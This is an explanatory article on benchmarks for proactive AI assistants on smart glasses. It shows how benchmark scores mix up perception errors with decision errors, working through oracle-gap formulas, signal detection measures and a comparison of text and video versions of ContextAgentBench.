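# Telling perception errors from decision errors in benchmarks for proactive assistants on wearable devices

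## What these benchmarks give an agent and what they score

A proactive agent is an AI assistant that decides, without being asked, whether to offer help. On a wearable device, usually a pair of smart glasses, it works from egocentric recordings, which are video and sound captured from the wearer's position, sometimes with motion, location or heart readings. Since 2025 researchers have published several benchmarks for such agents. Each benchmark is a fixed collection of recordings or scene descriptions with reference answers, and the score reflects how well the agent's behaviour agrees with those answers. A low score shows that the agent helped badly, but not whether it misread the scene or read it correctly and then chose badly, and these two faults need different fixes.

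*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left. Suppose she wears camera glasses and earphones. The camera captures a few shaky frames of a kerb, a shelter and the back of a bus, and the microphones pick up traffic, an engine and perhaps a muttered word. The agent has to work out from this that it should offer her the next departures from that stop and, if the wait is long, another way to travel. To prepare the offer, it calls tools, which are small programs with fixed names and inputs. One returns the wearer's position and another the time. CheckBusSchedule takes a stop's name and returns its timetable. BookUber takes a starting point and a destination and orders a car.

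The offer is appropriate because the bus is pulling away. A fact that makes help appropriate or inappropriate is called a cue. If the wearer has just waved a friend off on that bus, for example, a timetable is a nuisance. In a perception error, the agent misses, misreads or invents a cue. It overlooks the bus, thinks the bus is arriving, or reports a bus where there is a delivery van. In a decision error, the agent has the cue right but chooses the wrong response, tool or moment. It registers that the bus is gone but stays silent, fetches the weather, or brings up the timetable when the wearer is already halfway home. If the agent stays silent, an observer can't tell from the silence alone whether it overlooked the bus or noticed it.

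One part of the case is hard to classify as either error, because nothing in the frames shows that the wearer wanted the bus. An agent that correctly identifies the running, the stop and the departing bus but infers the wrong wish has made a decision error on these definitions, though many people would call it a failure to understand the scene. In *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a separate level, context, between perception and action. Context is the information the device has about the wearer's habits, the surroundings, earlier events and the world at large. Yang and colleagues supply some of this as a "persona", a written note on who the wearer is and what she prefers. If the note is wrong, the offer can be wrong even when the agent makes no mistake in perception or reasoning.

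### Pipelines and end-to-end models

In a pipeline, separate models process the images, transcribe the sound and choose the action, passing their results along as text. Yang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and writes about them), to describe the video, and Whisper, a speech recogniser, to transcribe the sound. A language model then takes the description and transcript, along with the phone's notifications and the persona. It outputs its reasoning, a score from 1 to 5 for how strongly the moment calls for help, and a list of tools with their arguments. The agent acts if the score is 3 or more.

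The description is a machine-generated caption, and errors can enter at each step. The sampled frames may miss the second in which the bus pulls out, or the captioning model may leave the bus out or describe it as parked. Yang and colleagues tell their captioning model to write one or two sentences on the setting, objects, people, signs and visible activity, and to leave out the wearer's intentions. One sample caption in their prompt describes a user near a busy street, looking at a stop called "University". A caption like that would be true of the woman who missed her bus, but it would omit the departing bus, the only detail that matters. The transcript includes speech but omits the sound of the engine. The language model bases its decision on this text, so if the text doesn't mention the bus, the model can only guess that there was one.

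A two-sentence caption also leaves out some of the scene. Yang and colleagues observed that captions from an uninstructed model were often too sparse or too cluttered to support a decision, so they show the captioning model examples of useful descriptions. This is sensible, but it means that some of the judgement about what is relevant happens in the stage labelled perception.

In an end-to-end design, one multimodal model takes the recording and returns the action. *ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski et al., 2026) tests thirteen models this way. Once per second of video, the model receives the instructions, the ten most recent frames at one frame per second, and a list of its running tools and latest outputs. It replies with a structured message that contains a notification, a tool call or nothing. Because the model works directly from the frames, it can use details that a captioner would have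 left out, but there is no caption to check for how it interpreted the scene.

Errors enter here too, some of them hard to classify. A bus that drove off twelve seconds ago is no longer in the ten frames, and the agent knows about it only if it acted at the time. One could call that a failure of perception or of memory. The reply can also fail as a piece of formatting: Liao and colleagues count output that their program cannot parse as silence. A model that noticed the cue, decided correctly and botched the brackets receives the same mark as a model that noticed nothing. (VideoLLM-Online, one of their streaming models, narrated the scene in plain sentences and never produced a valid tool call.)

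*EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) pairs first-person video with dialogue that sometimes contradicts it, so the agent has to weigh one against the other. For example, the wearer may claim to have turned off a tap that is visibly running. An agent that stays silent may have failed to see the water, or may have seen it and believed the wearer.

Many test set-ups combine raw video or images with text descriptions. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives models the video directly. It supplies the sound as a Whisper transcript, because none of the models could process audio, and the wearer's earlier episodes as captions. The agent in *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) captions every short clip and also keeps an archive of images, which it searches largely to find old captions. The web-task benchmark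 *Ego2Web* (2026) gives raw video to Gemini models and still frames to GPT-4.1. The Claude models and GPT-5.4, which could not take video in that set-up, get captions from Gemini-3.1-Pro. Differences between agents' results on *Ego2Web* may therefore come from the form of input they received, and any mistakes in Gemini's captions are passed on to the agents that rely on them.

The same choice exists for sound. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares speech models that take audio directly with a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the audio for GPT-5. Even the off-the-shelf speech models do not receive exactly what the glasses recorded, because beamforming first merges the microphone channels into one, which loses much of the information about who is speaking from where.

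### The scored outputs and their measures

The simplest output is the decision whether to act. Each item in ContextAgentBench, the benchmark that accompanies the ContextAgent system, is one situation with one verdict. Proactive accuracy is the share of items on which the agent's decision to help or not matches the reference. A missed detection occurs when the agent stays silent although help was due, and a false detection occurs when it offers help that was not due. In the tables of Yang and colleagues, these three figures add up to one, apart from rounding (0.921, 0.057 and 0.020 for GPT-4o in one configuration), so the two error figures must be shares of all items. As a result, the false detection figure can be fairly low even for an agent that never stays quiet. If 80 of 100 items call for help, an agent that always speaks gets an accuracy of 0.80, no missed detections and a false detection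 figure of 0.20, although it interrupted the wearer in all 20 situations where it should have kept quiet. Tang and colleagues report false alarms as a share of the no-assistance cases, so the same agent would have a false alarm rate of 100%.

Yang and colleagues add a finer measure, the root mean square error between the agent's 1-to-5 score and the reference score, which penalizes a 4 less than a 1 when the reference is 5. *ProAgent* (2025), a system its designers tested on recordings from glasses and chest cameras, groups proactive accuracy and the two detection figures under timing accuracy. It counts help as correctly timed if it comes anywhere within a time window.

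Continuous video isn't divided into test items, and an agent could speak at any second. If correct silences counted, an agent that never spoke would score very well. The usual measures are therefore precision, the share of the agent's offers that match an occasion for help, and recall, the share of those occasions that the agent caught. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are. Even a low rate of unwanted offers can reduce precision sharply. The everyday part of ProactEgoMem has 1,242 annotated events in 300 clips with an average length of 192 seconds, or about four events per clip. An agent that caught all four but also spoke in 2% of the remaining seconds would make nearly four unwanted offers per clip, so its precision would be about one half.

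All this depends on what counts as a match. Gong and colleagues, whose benchmark is called EgoServe, set three conditions for a correct offer:

- it comes within a tolerance window around the annotated moment;
- it is of the right type, for instance a safety alert rather than a reminder;
- its content is relevant to the need and fits the scene.

The first two count toward precision and recall. For the third, a language model grades each response from 1 to 5, but only when the first two hold, so an agent that is rarely right can still score high on response quality. Liao and colleagues match each of the agent's actions to at most one reference event, and the two must be close in time and similar in meaning, as judged by a language model. An agent that speaks at the right time about the wrong object therefore gets both a false alarm for its message and a miss for the event.

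Some benchmarks also measure how far the agent's timing was from the annotated moment. Tang and colleagues report the mean absolute timing error and the mean signed error, which is negative when the agent speaks too early on average. Liao and colleagues report the share of matched actions that start within 0.2 seconds of the annotated moment. This share excludes unmatched events, so a model that rarely finds anything can still score well. The tolerance is also tight for an agent that receives one frame per second and can act only when a frame arrives. If the annotated moments are spread evenly between frames, about two in five fall within 0.2 seconds of a frame. When the agent has to keep a tool running, for instance to track a tap until somebody turns it off, Liao and colleagues measure overlap, which is the time that the agent's interval and the reference interval share, divided by the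 total time they cover together. If the tap runs from second 10 to second 40 and the tracker from 20 to 50, the overlap is 20/40, or 0.5. An event that the agent missed counts as zero.

In WAGIBench (Veerabadran and colleagues), the model outputs a goal, such as searching for whether a certain item can go in the recycling. The model either picks the goal from four options or writes it out, and a language-model grader scores written goals 1, 0.5 or 0 for relevance. Every recording has a goal, so silence is never the right answer and the benchmark does not test restraint.

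The last scores cover tool calls. Suppose the reference answer for the missed bus lists four tools: position, time, bus schedule and car booking. The agent calls time, bus schedule and weather. Two of its three calls are correct (precision 0.67), and they cover two of the four tools it needed (recall 0.50), which gives an F1 of 0.57. Yang and colleagues then check the arguments for the correctly chosen tools, and one wrong argument fails the whole item. If the agent calls CheckBusSchedule with the wrong stop name, the error is counted under tool calling, although the cause may be a sign that the captioner could not read.

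### Why wearable recordings are hard to read

The survey *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) describes the input to smart glasses as a stream with six parts: video; speech and ambient sound; motion and location; gaze, hands, nearby objects and body pose; the wearer's explicit commands; and the state and permissions of the device. Most benchmarks supply two or three of these, and the video is worse than what people usually use to test vision models.

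Yuan and colleagues say that following an object is much harder in egocentric video than in footage from a bystander's position because of head motion, rapid locomotion and hands that block the view. All three are worst when something is happening. The woman at the bus stop has been running, so the frames that contain the bus are blurred, and a cook's hands cover the thing that is about to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that field of view, shutter type and performance in low light set further limits. A cue near the edge of the frame is lost as soon as the wearer turns to look at her watch. The wearer also doesn't compose the picture, whereas a phone user would step closer to the timetable before photographing it. *WearVQA*, a benchmark of questions about single images from wearables, includes pictures that are occluded, badly lit, blurry or "unzoomed", meaning that the part that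 matters is small.

An outward-facing camera mostly leaves the wearer out of the recording. It captures her hands and occasionally her feet, but not her face or posture, where a human companion would look for signs of disappointment. Yuan and colleagues describe attempts to reconstruct the body from head movement alone, and more recent attempts that combine video with motion sensors because the body blocks much of the camera's view of itself. Wind, the rustle of the wearer's movements, and bystanders' speech that is not meant for the device make the audio harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues made 58% of their recordings in noisy places.

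Tang and colleagues include cases where no assistance is needed because most situations in real use are like this. Events in benchmark clips are much closer together than in daily life, with as many as four in three minutes. Hardware limits make the quiet periods harder to handle. Yuan and colleagues put the typical battery of smart glasses at 200 to 300 mAh, less than a twentieth of a phone's, and some devices save power by running a small monitoring chip while the main processor sleeps until something wakes it. A cue that arrives while the processor is asleep may never reach the model, and a benchmark that replays a complete recording cannot measure these misses.

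Some benchmarks relevant to perception and decision do not test unrequested help. Ego2Web starts from an instruction, as does most of WearVox, except for the task of ignoring speech not meant for the device. *EgoMemReason* (2026) consists of questions about week-long video. *VitalAgent* (2026) comes with VitalBench, which combines questions with continuous monitoring of two heart signals, ECG (electrical) and PPG (optical).

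| Benchmark | Date | Inputs | Scored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextAgentBench, Yang and colleagues | 2025 | Written scene descriptions, notifications, persona; video and audio for a 300-item subset | Whether to help; tools and arguments |
| WAGIBench, Veerabadran and colleagues | October 2025 | Video, audio, app data, past episodes | The wearer's goal |
| Field recordings of *ProAgent* | December 2025 | Video, audio, motion, GPS | Whether to help, within a time window; response quality |
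| WearVox, Lin and colleagues | December 2025 | Multichannel audio from glasses | Answers, tool calls, translations; silence when others speak |
| *Ego2Web* | March 2026 | Video, still frames or captions, plus an instruction | Completion of a web task |
| *EgoMemReason* | May 2026 | Week-long video | Answers about entities, events and habits |
| VitalBench, *VitalAgent* | May 2026 | ECG and PPG | Answers to questions; alerts |
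| EgoServe, Gong and colleagues | July 2026 | Continuous video | Moment, type and quality of help |
| EgoArgus, Tang and colleagues | August 2026 | Video and dialogue | Answers to questions; whether, when and how to help |
| ProactEgoMem, Liao and colleagues | October 2026 | Continuous video | Notifications, start and stop of tools, later answers |

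## How a perception error ends up in the decision score

### A formula for the mixed score

Take only the items on which help is due, so that every item contains a cue. Write p for the chance that the agent perceives the cue, r for the chance that it then decides correctly, and g for the chance that it gets the item right without having perceived the cue. The agent perceives the cue on a fraction p of the items and gets a fraction r of those right. On the remaining 1 − p it has to do without the cue, and it gets a fraction g right. Its expected score is

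score = pr + (1 − p)g

Now replace the agent's own perception with an oracle description, a text that states the cue accurately. Every cue gets through, p becomes 1, and the score rises to r. The rise is the oracle gap:

oracle gap = r − pr − (1 − p)g = (1 − p)(r − g)

With p = 0.7, r = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the score is 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65 and the gap is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The agent loses 35 points out of 100. Accurate perception would restore 15 of them, but not the other 20, because the agent decides wrongly on one item in five even when it has the cue.

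The term g is easy to forget, and it can be large. An assistant could suggest a timetable to the woman who missed her bus just from her position next to a bus stop and a persona that mentions a daily commute, even if the camera was in her bag. A random pick is right a quarter of the time on the four-option goal questions of Veerabadran and colleagues.

The gap is a product, so it is small whenever either factor is small. An agent with p = 0.95, r = 0.8 and g = 0.2 scores 0.77 and has a gap of 0.03. An agent with p = 0.4, r = 0.8 and g = 0.75 has the same score and gap, but it misses most of the cues and guesses well. If we used the gap to measure perception, both agents would seem to perceive well. A blind baseline, the score of a model that gets no recording, would separate them because it estimates g.

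The gap also shrinks when the agent makes poor use of the cues it has, since r is then close to g. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark for household agents, has a simulated portion in which the true positions of people and sounds are known. When its designers gave an agent these true readings in place of its own estimates, the share of correctly achieved goals rose only from 47.1% to 51.1%. Perception in the untreated run may have been good or bad, but repairing it left nearly half of the goals unmet. (The true readings covered people's locations, the direction of their heads and the sources of sounds, so other perception errors may have remained.)

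*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) applies the same formula to voice agents on telephone lines. In each of 183 scenarios, the caller's words stay the same, but a change in the voice or background changes which tool call the agent should make. A separate multiple-choice question about what is audible gives an estimate of p. For the four leading systems, perfect recognition would add 0.04 (the oracle gap) to a score from 0 to 1, and perfect decisions on the cues they already recognise would add 0.28 (p(1 − r)). Across all systems with usable answers, the figures are 0.13 and 0.22. Mangla chose this analysis after looking at the data, so it is exploratory.

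The multiple-choice question needs a correction because an agent can guess the cue as well as the action. If an agent picks the right answer out of four 70% of the time, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it recognises only (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60% of the cues. Without the correction, lucky guesses count as perception, and the wrong decisions that follow them lower r, the share of right decisions on recognised cues. In Mangla's data, the correction raises r from 0.45 to 0.53 for the pooled systems.

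### Equal scores, different repairs

Suppose two agents stay silent whenever they miss a cue, so g is 0. The first perceives 60% of the cues and acts on 95% of those, while the second perceives 95% and acts on 60%. Both agents help on 57% of the occasions when they should. Perfect decisions would raise the first agent's score only to 60%, while perfect perception would raise it to 95%. For the second agent, perfect perception would add three points and perfect decisions would add 38. A team that knows only the 57% score could easily spend a year improving the step that can add only three points.

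Two calls in Mangla's benchmark show the same contrast. In a pharmacy call, a caller asks between gasps for an inhaler refill, and the right action is to pass the call to a clinician. All four leading systems processed the refill without recognising the breathlessness. In a utility call, a customer agrees to have their service disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, and the rules require a hold. All four systems recognised the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none applied the hold. A more accurate description of the sound would give the systems new information only in the pharmacy call.

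### Why silence conceals missed cues

When a score counts correct silences, an agent also gets credit for quiet moments when it noticed nothing. In a benchmark with 1,000 moments, 100 of which need help, an agent might perceive half of the cues, act on all of those and never raise a false alarm. It would be right on 50 of the 100 moments that need help and on all 900 quiet ones, so its accuracy would be 95%, although its recall would be 50%. An agent that never speaks would have an accuracy of 90%. Missing half of the cues therefore lowers accuracy by five points, or by half a point if only 10 of the 1,000 moments need help.

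The oracle gap shrinks in the same way. Accurate descriptions would raise the half-blind agent's overall accuracy from 95% to 100%, a gap of 5 points, but the gap is 50 points on the items where help was due. Anyone who reports an oracle gap on a benchmark with many quiet moments should therefore report it separately for those items.

*GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about where a photograph was taken, rejects raw accuracy for this reason and because the experimenters choose the proportion of false claims. The opposite distortion can also occur. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of models that assess damaged buildings, points out that when a test contains many severe cases, a model that reports severe damage more readily can gain recall, accuracy and F1 while its ability to tell severe cases from the rest stays the same or gets worse.

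Silence is also harder to diagnose than a wrong offer, because it leaves an empty log. When the agent offers a timetable for the wrong stop, the offer suggests that the agent misread a sign.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for speaking

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate poor discrimination from reluctance. It treats the agent as an observer who has, at each moment, some amount of evidence that help is due, and who speaks when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence tends to be stronger when help really is due, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive c means a reluctant agent. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate (the share of quiet moments on which the agent speaks) and z the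 function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An agent with 57% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.82 and a c of 0.73. If its developers moved only the threshold, to the midpoint, it would catch about 82% of the occasions and speak on 18% of the quiet moments. On the 1,000 moments above, it would make 25 more good offers and about 118 more unwanted ones. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms, so the agent needs better sensitivity to get more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time.

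*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models with nearly equal accuracy and opposite faults. They were tested on When2Call, a set of text questions on which a language model should sometimes call a tool and sometimes not. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of question is 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely calls the tool even where it should, while Phi calls it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't. Their sensitivity is about equal, so Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

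Dong and colleagues also changed the threshold on its own. To make four models more likely to act, they added a fixed direction to each model's internal activations, then trained the original model to imitate the altered version. All four became more likely to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. Their accuracy on held-out questions rose by one to five points because all four had started out biased against acting. On other benchmarks, where some of the models had started out biased toward acting, the same change mostly lowered accuracy or left it about the same.

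On EgoServe's safety alerts, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-Plus differ both in how well they detect hazards and in how readily they warn. Gong and colleagues report a precision of 7.0% and a recall of 59.8% for GPT-5-mini, against 8.8% and 3.7% for Qwen. The benchmark has 241 annotated safety alerts, so if each counts as at most one hit, GPT-5-mini issued roughly 2,060 warnings and Qwen about 100. Reluctance can't fully explain Qwen's low recall, because an agent that was merely more cautious should be much more precise. If the recordings contain 10,000 moments without a hazard, d′ is about 1.1 for GPT-5-mini and 0.6 for Qwen, and c is about 0.3 and 2.1. The 10,000 is a guess, because a continuous video has no fixed number of occasions for silence, but with 100,000 Qwen is still both more reluctant to warn and less able to tell hazardous moments from safe ones.

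However, low sensitivity doesn't always mean a perception error. In Dong and colleagues' main test, which uses only text, a sentence states that a room is very dry and the model has to say whether using a humidifier is wise. Nothing is hard to see, yet twelve of the 44 models could barely distinguish the situations that called for the tool from those that didn't. On a video benchmark, the same low d′ could come from the camera, the captioning model or a failure to understand that a beeping monitor matters.

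A high c doesn't always indicate reluctance either. The half-blind agent of the earlier example has 50% hits and no false alarms. Because z(0) is infinite, the rates need a correction, and a common one adds half a case to each count and one to each total. This gives a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about 1.6, the profile of an excellent but very hesitant observer. In fact the agent fails to perceive half of the cues and acts without hesitation on the rest. The theory assumes that evidence varies smoothly along a bell curve, which isn't true of an agent that either registers the bus or doesn't. *FearCaut-Qwen* also reports A′, an index that doesn't assume bell curves, but no index computed from the same two rates can recover which cues the agent perceived. The two agents with 57% hits would likewise have the same d′ and c if their false-alarm rates were equal.

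Varying the threshold for speaking also helps tell perception errors from decision errors. With ContextAgent, for example, an experimenter can lower the required score from 3 to 2 and recompute the hits and false alarms. An agent that noticed the cues but hesitated should gain many hits and few false alarms, because the cues have probably raised its scores. For an agent that missed the cues, the lower threshold turns misses into hits only at the same rate as it turns correct silences into false alarms.

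The other method is to ask about the scene directly and compute d′ separately for the answers and the actions, as Mangla did. Human volunteers recognised cues better than the four leading systems (a d′ of 2.47 against 1.96), but the actions of three of those systems separated the cases better than the volunteers' actions did. This may be because many scenarios gave the systems written rules that the volunteers had not seen.

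Dong and colleagues note that when the reference answers are plain yes or no, the criterion c depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark, so its values can't be compared across benchmarks. It also reflects any preference for a particular answer word. When they reworded their questions so that "no" meant "act", the apparent reluctance to act in four of 16 models turned out to be mostly a preference for the word "no".

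### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that p and r are independent across items, but a dark, shaky clip in which the bus is hard to see may also be one in which the wearer's wishes are hard to guess. Suppose half the items are easy, with p and r both at 0.9, and half are hard, with both at 0.5, while g is 0.2 throughout. The agent scores 0.59. Overall, it perceives 70% of the cues and decides correctly on 76% of the cues it perceives, so the formula gives an oracle gap of 0.3 × (0.76 − 0.2), or about 0.17. The true gap is 0.11, because the cues the agent missed were mostly in hard scenes, where it would often have decided wrongly even with an accurate description.

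A single value of p is also a simplification. *Where It Breaks* (2026) examines an agent that plays Pac-Man from screenshots. The model transcribed all 24 separate screenshots perfectly when it always chose its most probable output, and 69 of 72 transcriptions were perfect when its output was partly random. During play, 18 of 20 readings of the whole map were exact, as were 131 of 138 readings of the characters' positions. So p ranges from 0.90 to 1, depending on the task and setting. In both faulty maps, the model reported empty floor at a spot it couldn't see. An agent that relies on an invented fact may do worse than one with no information, so g depends on whether the agent missed the cue or misread it.

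Sometimes it isn't clear whether the agent perceived the cue. Before gemini-3.7-flash, one of the leading systems, acted on a call, Mangla had it write a sentence about how the caller sounded. On 30 emotional calls, it understated, denied or mislabelled the caller's state, for instance writing "stressed and weary" for sobbing, and then did what the words alone suggested. On 22 of those calls, it had picked the right emotion in the multiple-choice question. These 22 errors count as decision errors if perception is judged by the multiple-choice answers, but as perception errors if it is judged by the system's own descriptions.

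Perception can also depend on the decision step. When the agent of Gong and colleagues looks back at earlier footage, its reasoning model writes a search query, and a vision-language model uses that query to describe the old frames again. If the query is poor, the description may omit the cue. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) studies this problem in a simpler setting. The agent receives small glimpses of a handwritten digit and chooses where to look next. If it misreads the digit because it looked in the wrong place, a decision error has caused a perception error. An oracle description corrects both errors at once, so the resulting improvement doesn't measure perception alone.

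### No fixed share of the failure belongs to perception

People who have measured both components usually want to know which is responsible for how much. Often there's no answer. Suppose that a pipeline with a weak captioning model and a weak reasoning model scores 50, and that its designers try replacing each of them:

| | Weak reasoner | Better reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak captioner | 50 | 55 |
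| Better captioner | 60 | 80 |

Replacing both the captioner and the reasoner adds 30 points. If the designers replace the captioner first, it adds 10 points and the reasoner adds 20. If they replace the reasoner first, it adds 5 points and the captioner adds 25. Perception therefore accounts for a third or five sixths of the shortfall, depending on the order. Fifteen of the 30 points appear only when both components are better, since a better reasoner helps more with a better description, and vice versa.

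The formula produces these four scores if the better captioner raises p from 0.25 to 1, the better reasoner raises r from 0.6 to 0.8, and g is 0.467. The 15 shared points are the change in p times the change in r. This kind of interaction follows from multiplying p by r, so it doesn't require any unusual dependence between the two components.

Averaging over the orders gives the captioner 17.5 of the 30 points. This average is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. It is a fair convention, but repairing only the captioner will not add 17.5 points. Mangla used the Shapley value to divide the difference between human volunteers and the voice agents. With raw answers to the multiple-choice question, deciding accounted for 0.10 more of the difference than hearing did. After the correction for guessing, neither clearly accounted for more.

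An experiment with real models shows how much can depend on a combination that was not tested. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model, solved 22% from the images and 34.5% when it first described each image in words. With descriptions by the stronger GPT-4o, LLaVA solved 82.5%, close to the 93% that GPT-4o reached on its own (both models are now old). Wang and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. Better descriptions raised LLaVA's score by 48 points, but they did not run GPT-4o on LLaVA's descriptions, so we don't know how much better descriptions help a stronger reasoner. If GPT-4o scored 45% with LLaVA's descriptions, better ones would add 48 points for it too. If it could make sense of poor descriptions and scored 80%, better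 ones would add only 13.

Counting errors by type doesn't avoid the problem. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of agents that steer a camera on spoken or written request, recomputed accuracy by counting every item with a perception error as correct. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 82.0%, so the study attributes 46.7% of the errors to perception. This calculation assumes that correct perception always leads to a correct decision. In the example with p = 0.7, r = 0.8 and g = 0.3, it gives an accuracy of 0.86, but accurate perception would yield only 0.80.

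Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a perception error hides any reasoning error that follows it. In a sample of puzzles from Mini-ARC, a set of small coloured grids, having GPT-4o describe the images first reduced perception errors from 39 to 24. Reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the total fell only from 44 to 37. Better perception exposed reasoning errors that offset more than half of the drop in perception errors.

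### The dispute over whether perception is a confound

Wang and colleagues argue that, for some benchmarks, researchers must remove the effect of perception from the score. Researchers commonly treat grid puzzles of this kind as tests of abstract reasoning and attribute low scores to weak reasoning. But people also find the puzzles much harder when they receive the grids as rows of digits, although the underlying rule is the same. If the format changes the score this much, a low score is poor evidence of weak reasoning.

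The objection is that perception is part of an assistant's job. If the woman at the bus stop isn't told the next departure, it makes no difference to her whether the agent failed to see the bus or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A benchmark that supplied perfect descriptions would remove the blur, the glare and the hands in front of the lens, which are much of what makes wearable assistance difficult. Deciding what to look at also takes judgement, so an agent that reasons well about text someone else prepared may still be a bad assistant. On this view the combined score is the right one, and requiring the right moment, type and content together is a strength of EgoServe.

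The objection is correct for judging a product. A buyer comparing two pairs of glasses should want the combined score, measured on recordings as bad as the ones the glasses will produce. But the objection doesn't apply to claims about judgement or intent inference, such as that a model can't work out what people want or doesn't know when to interrupt. These claims are about r, and a low combined score is possible at any value of r if p is low enough and guessing doesn't help.

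Claims about r require a comparison in which both sides have the same information. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents that manage a warehouse's stock, compares each agent with a reference policy that receives the same observations and never the hidden state. If the reference also received the hidden state, the agents' shortfall might come from missing information rather than bad policy. The reference still has an advantage, because it receives the exact probabilities by which the simulated world changes, while the agents receive a description in words.

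Researchers sometimes overlook this limit when they draw conclusions about proactive agents. Gong and colleagues criticise earlier systems for conflating event detection with the decision to intervene. They then infer from their own combined scores that the main bottleneck is well-timed and relevant intervention rather than missed opportunities, because recall is higher than precision on average. Yet their best system has an average recall of 17.8%, so it misses more than four in five opportunities. The low precision is also ambiguous, because a warning counts as a false detection whether the captioning model hallucinated the knife or the wearer was safely handling a real one.

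## Written scene descriptions compared with real recordings in ContextAgentBench

The agent's input and the source of the correct answers limit what a benchmark's scores can show about perception. The input may be recordings, machine captions or text that somebody wrote. If the agent reads the same text that somebody used to derive the answer, it can't make a visual error such as overlooking a bus in a blurred frame. Any mistake must be a decision error, a misreading of the text or a fault in the answer itself. If the agent works from video but the answer comes from a text, the agent can also read the video correctly, decide sensibly and still be marked wrong because the video and the text disagree.

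Benchmark papers usually give both facts where they describe their data. The facts can differ between inputs in the same benchmark, as they do for WAGIBench's video and its captioned past episodes. ContextAgentBench is useful here because it has a text version and a version with video, and Yang and colleagues ran the same models on both.

### From 200 written scenes to 1,000 items

Yang and colleagues first had annotators describe situations from daily life in writing, without any recordings. Each description covered what the annotator saw and heard, which notifications arrived on the phone and, where it mattered, what kind of person the wearer was. The annotators gave each situation a reference "proactive score" on the agent's 1-to-5 scale and, if it called for help, listed the tools an agent should use. They then reviewed each other's items, partly to remove labels that called for too much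 help. This produced 200 examples.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash expanded the set to 1,000 items. The models received examples, the list of 20 tools and sample personas, with instructions to write more items for a given area of life, such as travel or cooking, and a given proactive score. Annotators checked whether the new items were reasonable, and a script checked their format.

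When the request for a scene includes the score, the correct answer is set before the scene is written. A model asked to write a travel scene that deserves a 5 might invent a missed bus, and it will mention that the bus is pulling away because the scene wouldn't deserve a 5 without that detail. So the text usually states the cue plainly and contains little else. A real street is full of things unrelated to the wearer's needs, and the camera may miss the cue.

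GPT-4o was therefore tested on items it had helped to write. This doesn't seem to have raised its score much, since Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote none of the items, reached 93.5% with the fullest prompt and GPT-4o reached 92.1%. A bigger worry is that models trained on these items learn how the three generators phrase scenes in which the assistant should help. Yang and colleagues trained their agent on six areas of life and tested it on the other three, where its accuracy reached 90.9%. But the same generators wrote the items for all nine areas, so a model that had learned only their phrasing could also have scored well.

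Accuracy depends only on whether the agent's score falls on the right side of the threshold of 3, so it measures little of how well the agent judges urgency. An agent that gives a 5 where the annotators gave a 3 is counted as correct, while a 2 in place of a 3 is a missed detection, just like a 1 in place of a 5. GPT-4o reached 92.1% accuracy, but its scores had a root mean square error of 1.5 on the five-point scale. If it had been off by four full points on every item it misclassified and exactly right on the rest, the error would have been only 1.1, so many of its correct verdicts must have come with the wrong score.

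### How the video came to match the text

The smaller version, ContextAgentBench-Lite, has 300 items with video or sound. Yang and colleagues selected text items at random and searched Pexels, a free stock footage website, for first-person clips that matched the written scenes. For items that contained a conversation, they recorded their own matching video and audio. People verified the 300 items, but Yang and colleagues do not describe any change to the scores or tool lists after the clips were added, so the correct answers still come from the text.

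If the text says that the wearer reaches the stop just after the bus has left, a search for matching footage might return a clip of somebody walking towards a stop where a bus is waiting. An agent that concludes from this clip that nobody needs a timetable is marked as missing a detection, even though the clip shows no departing bus. Tool arguments are even more likely to be affected by such mismatches. If the text calls the stop "University", the reference call contains that name, but a clip from another city will show a different name or none.

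On the Lite set, the reasoning model still receives only text: machine captions, a transcript and the written persona. Comparing the two versions therefore means comparing human-checked text with machine captions of footage chosen to fit such text.

### Scores on text and on captioned video

The table gives percentages for the text version first, then for the Lite set. "Persona examples" means the prompt contained ten worked examples with personas, a condition Yang and colleagues call ICL-P. For ContextAgent, they fine-tuned a small model on the task.

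| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Missed detections | False detections | Correct tool arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, persona examples | 92.1 → 85.0 | 6.1 → 13.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 59.6 → 35.2 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 78.5 → 72.0 | 19.7 → 26.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 24.6 → 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, persona examples | 91.5 → 76.0 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 4.4 → 21.0 | 49.5 → 20.5 |
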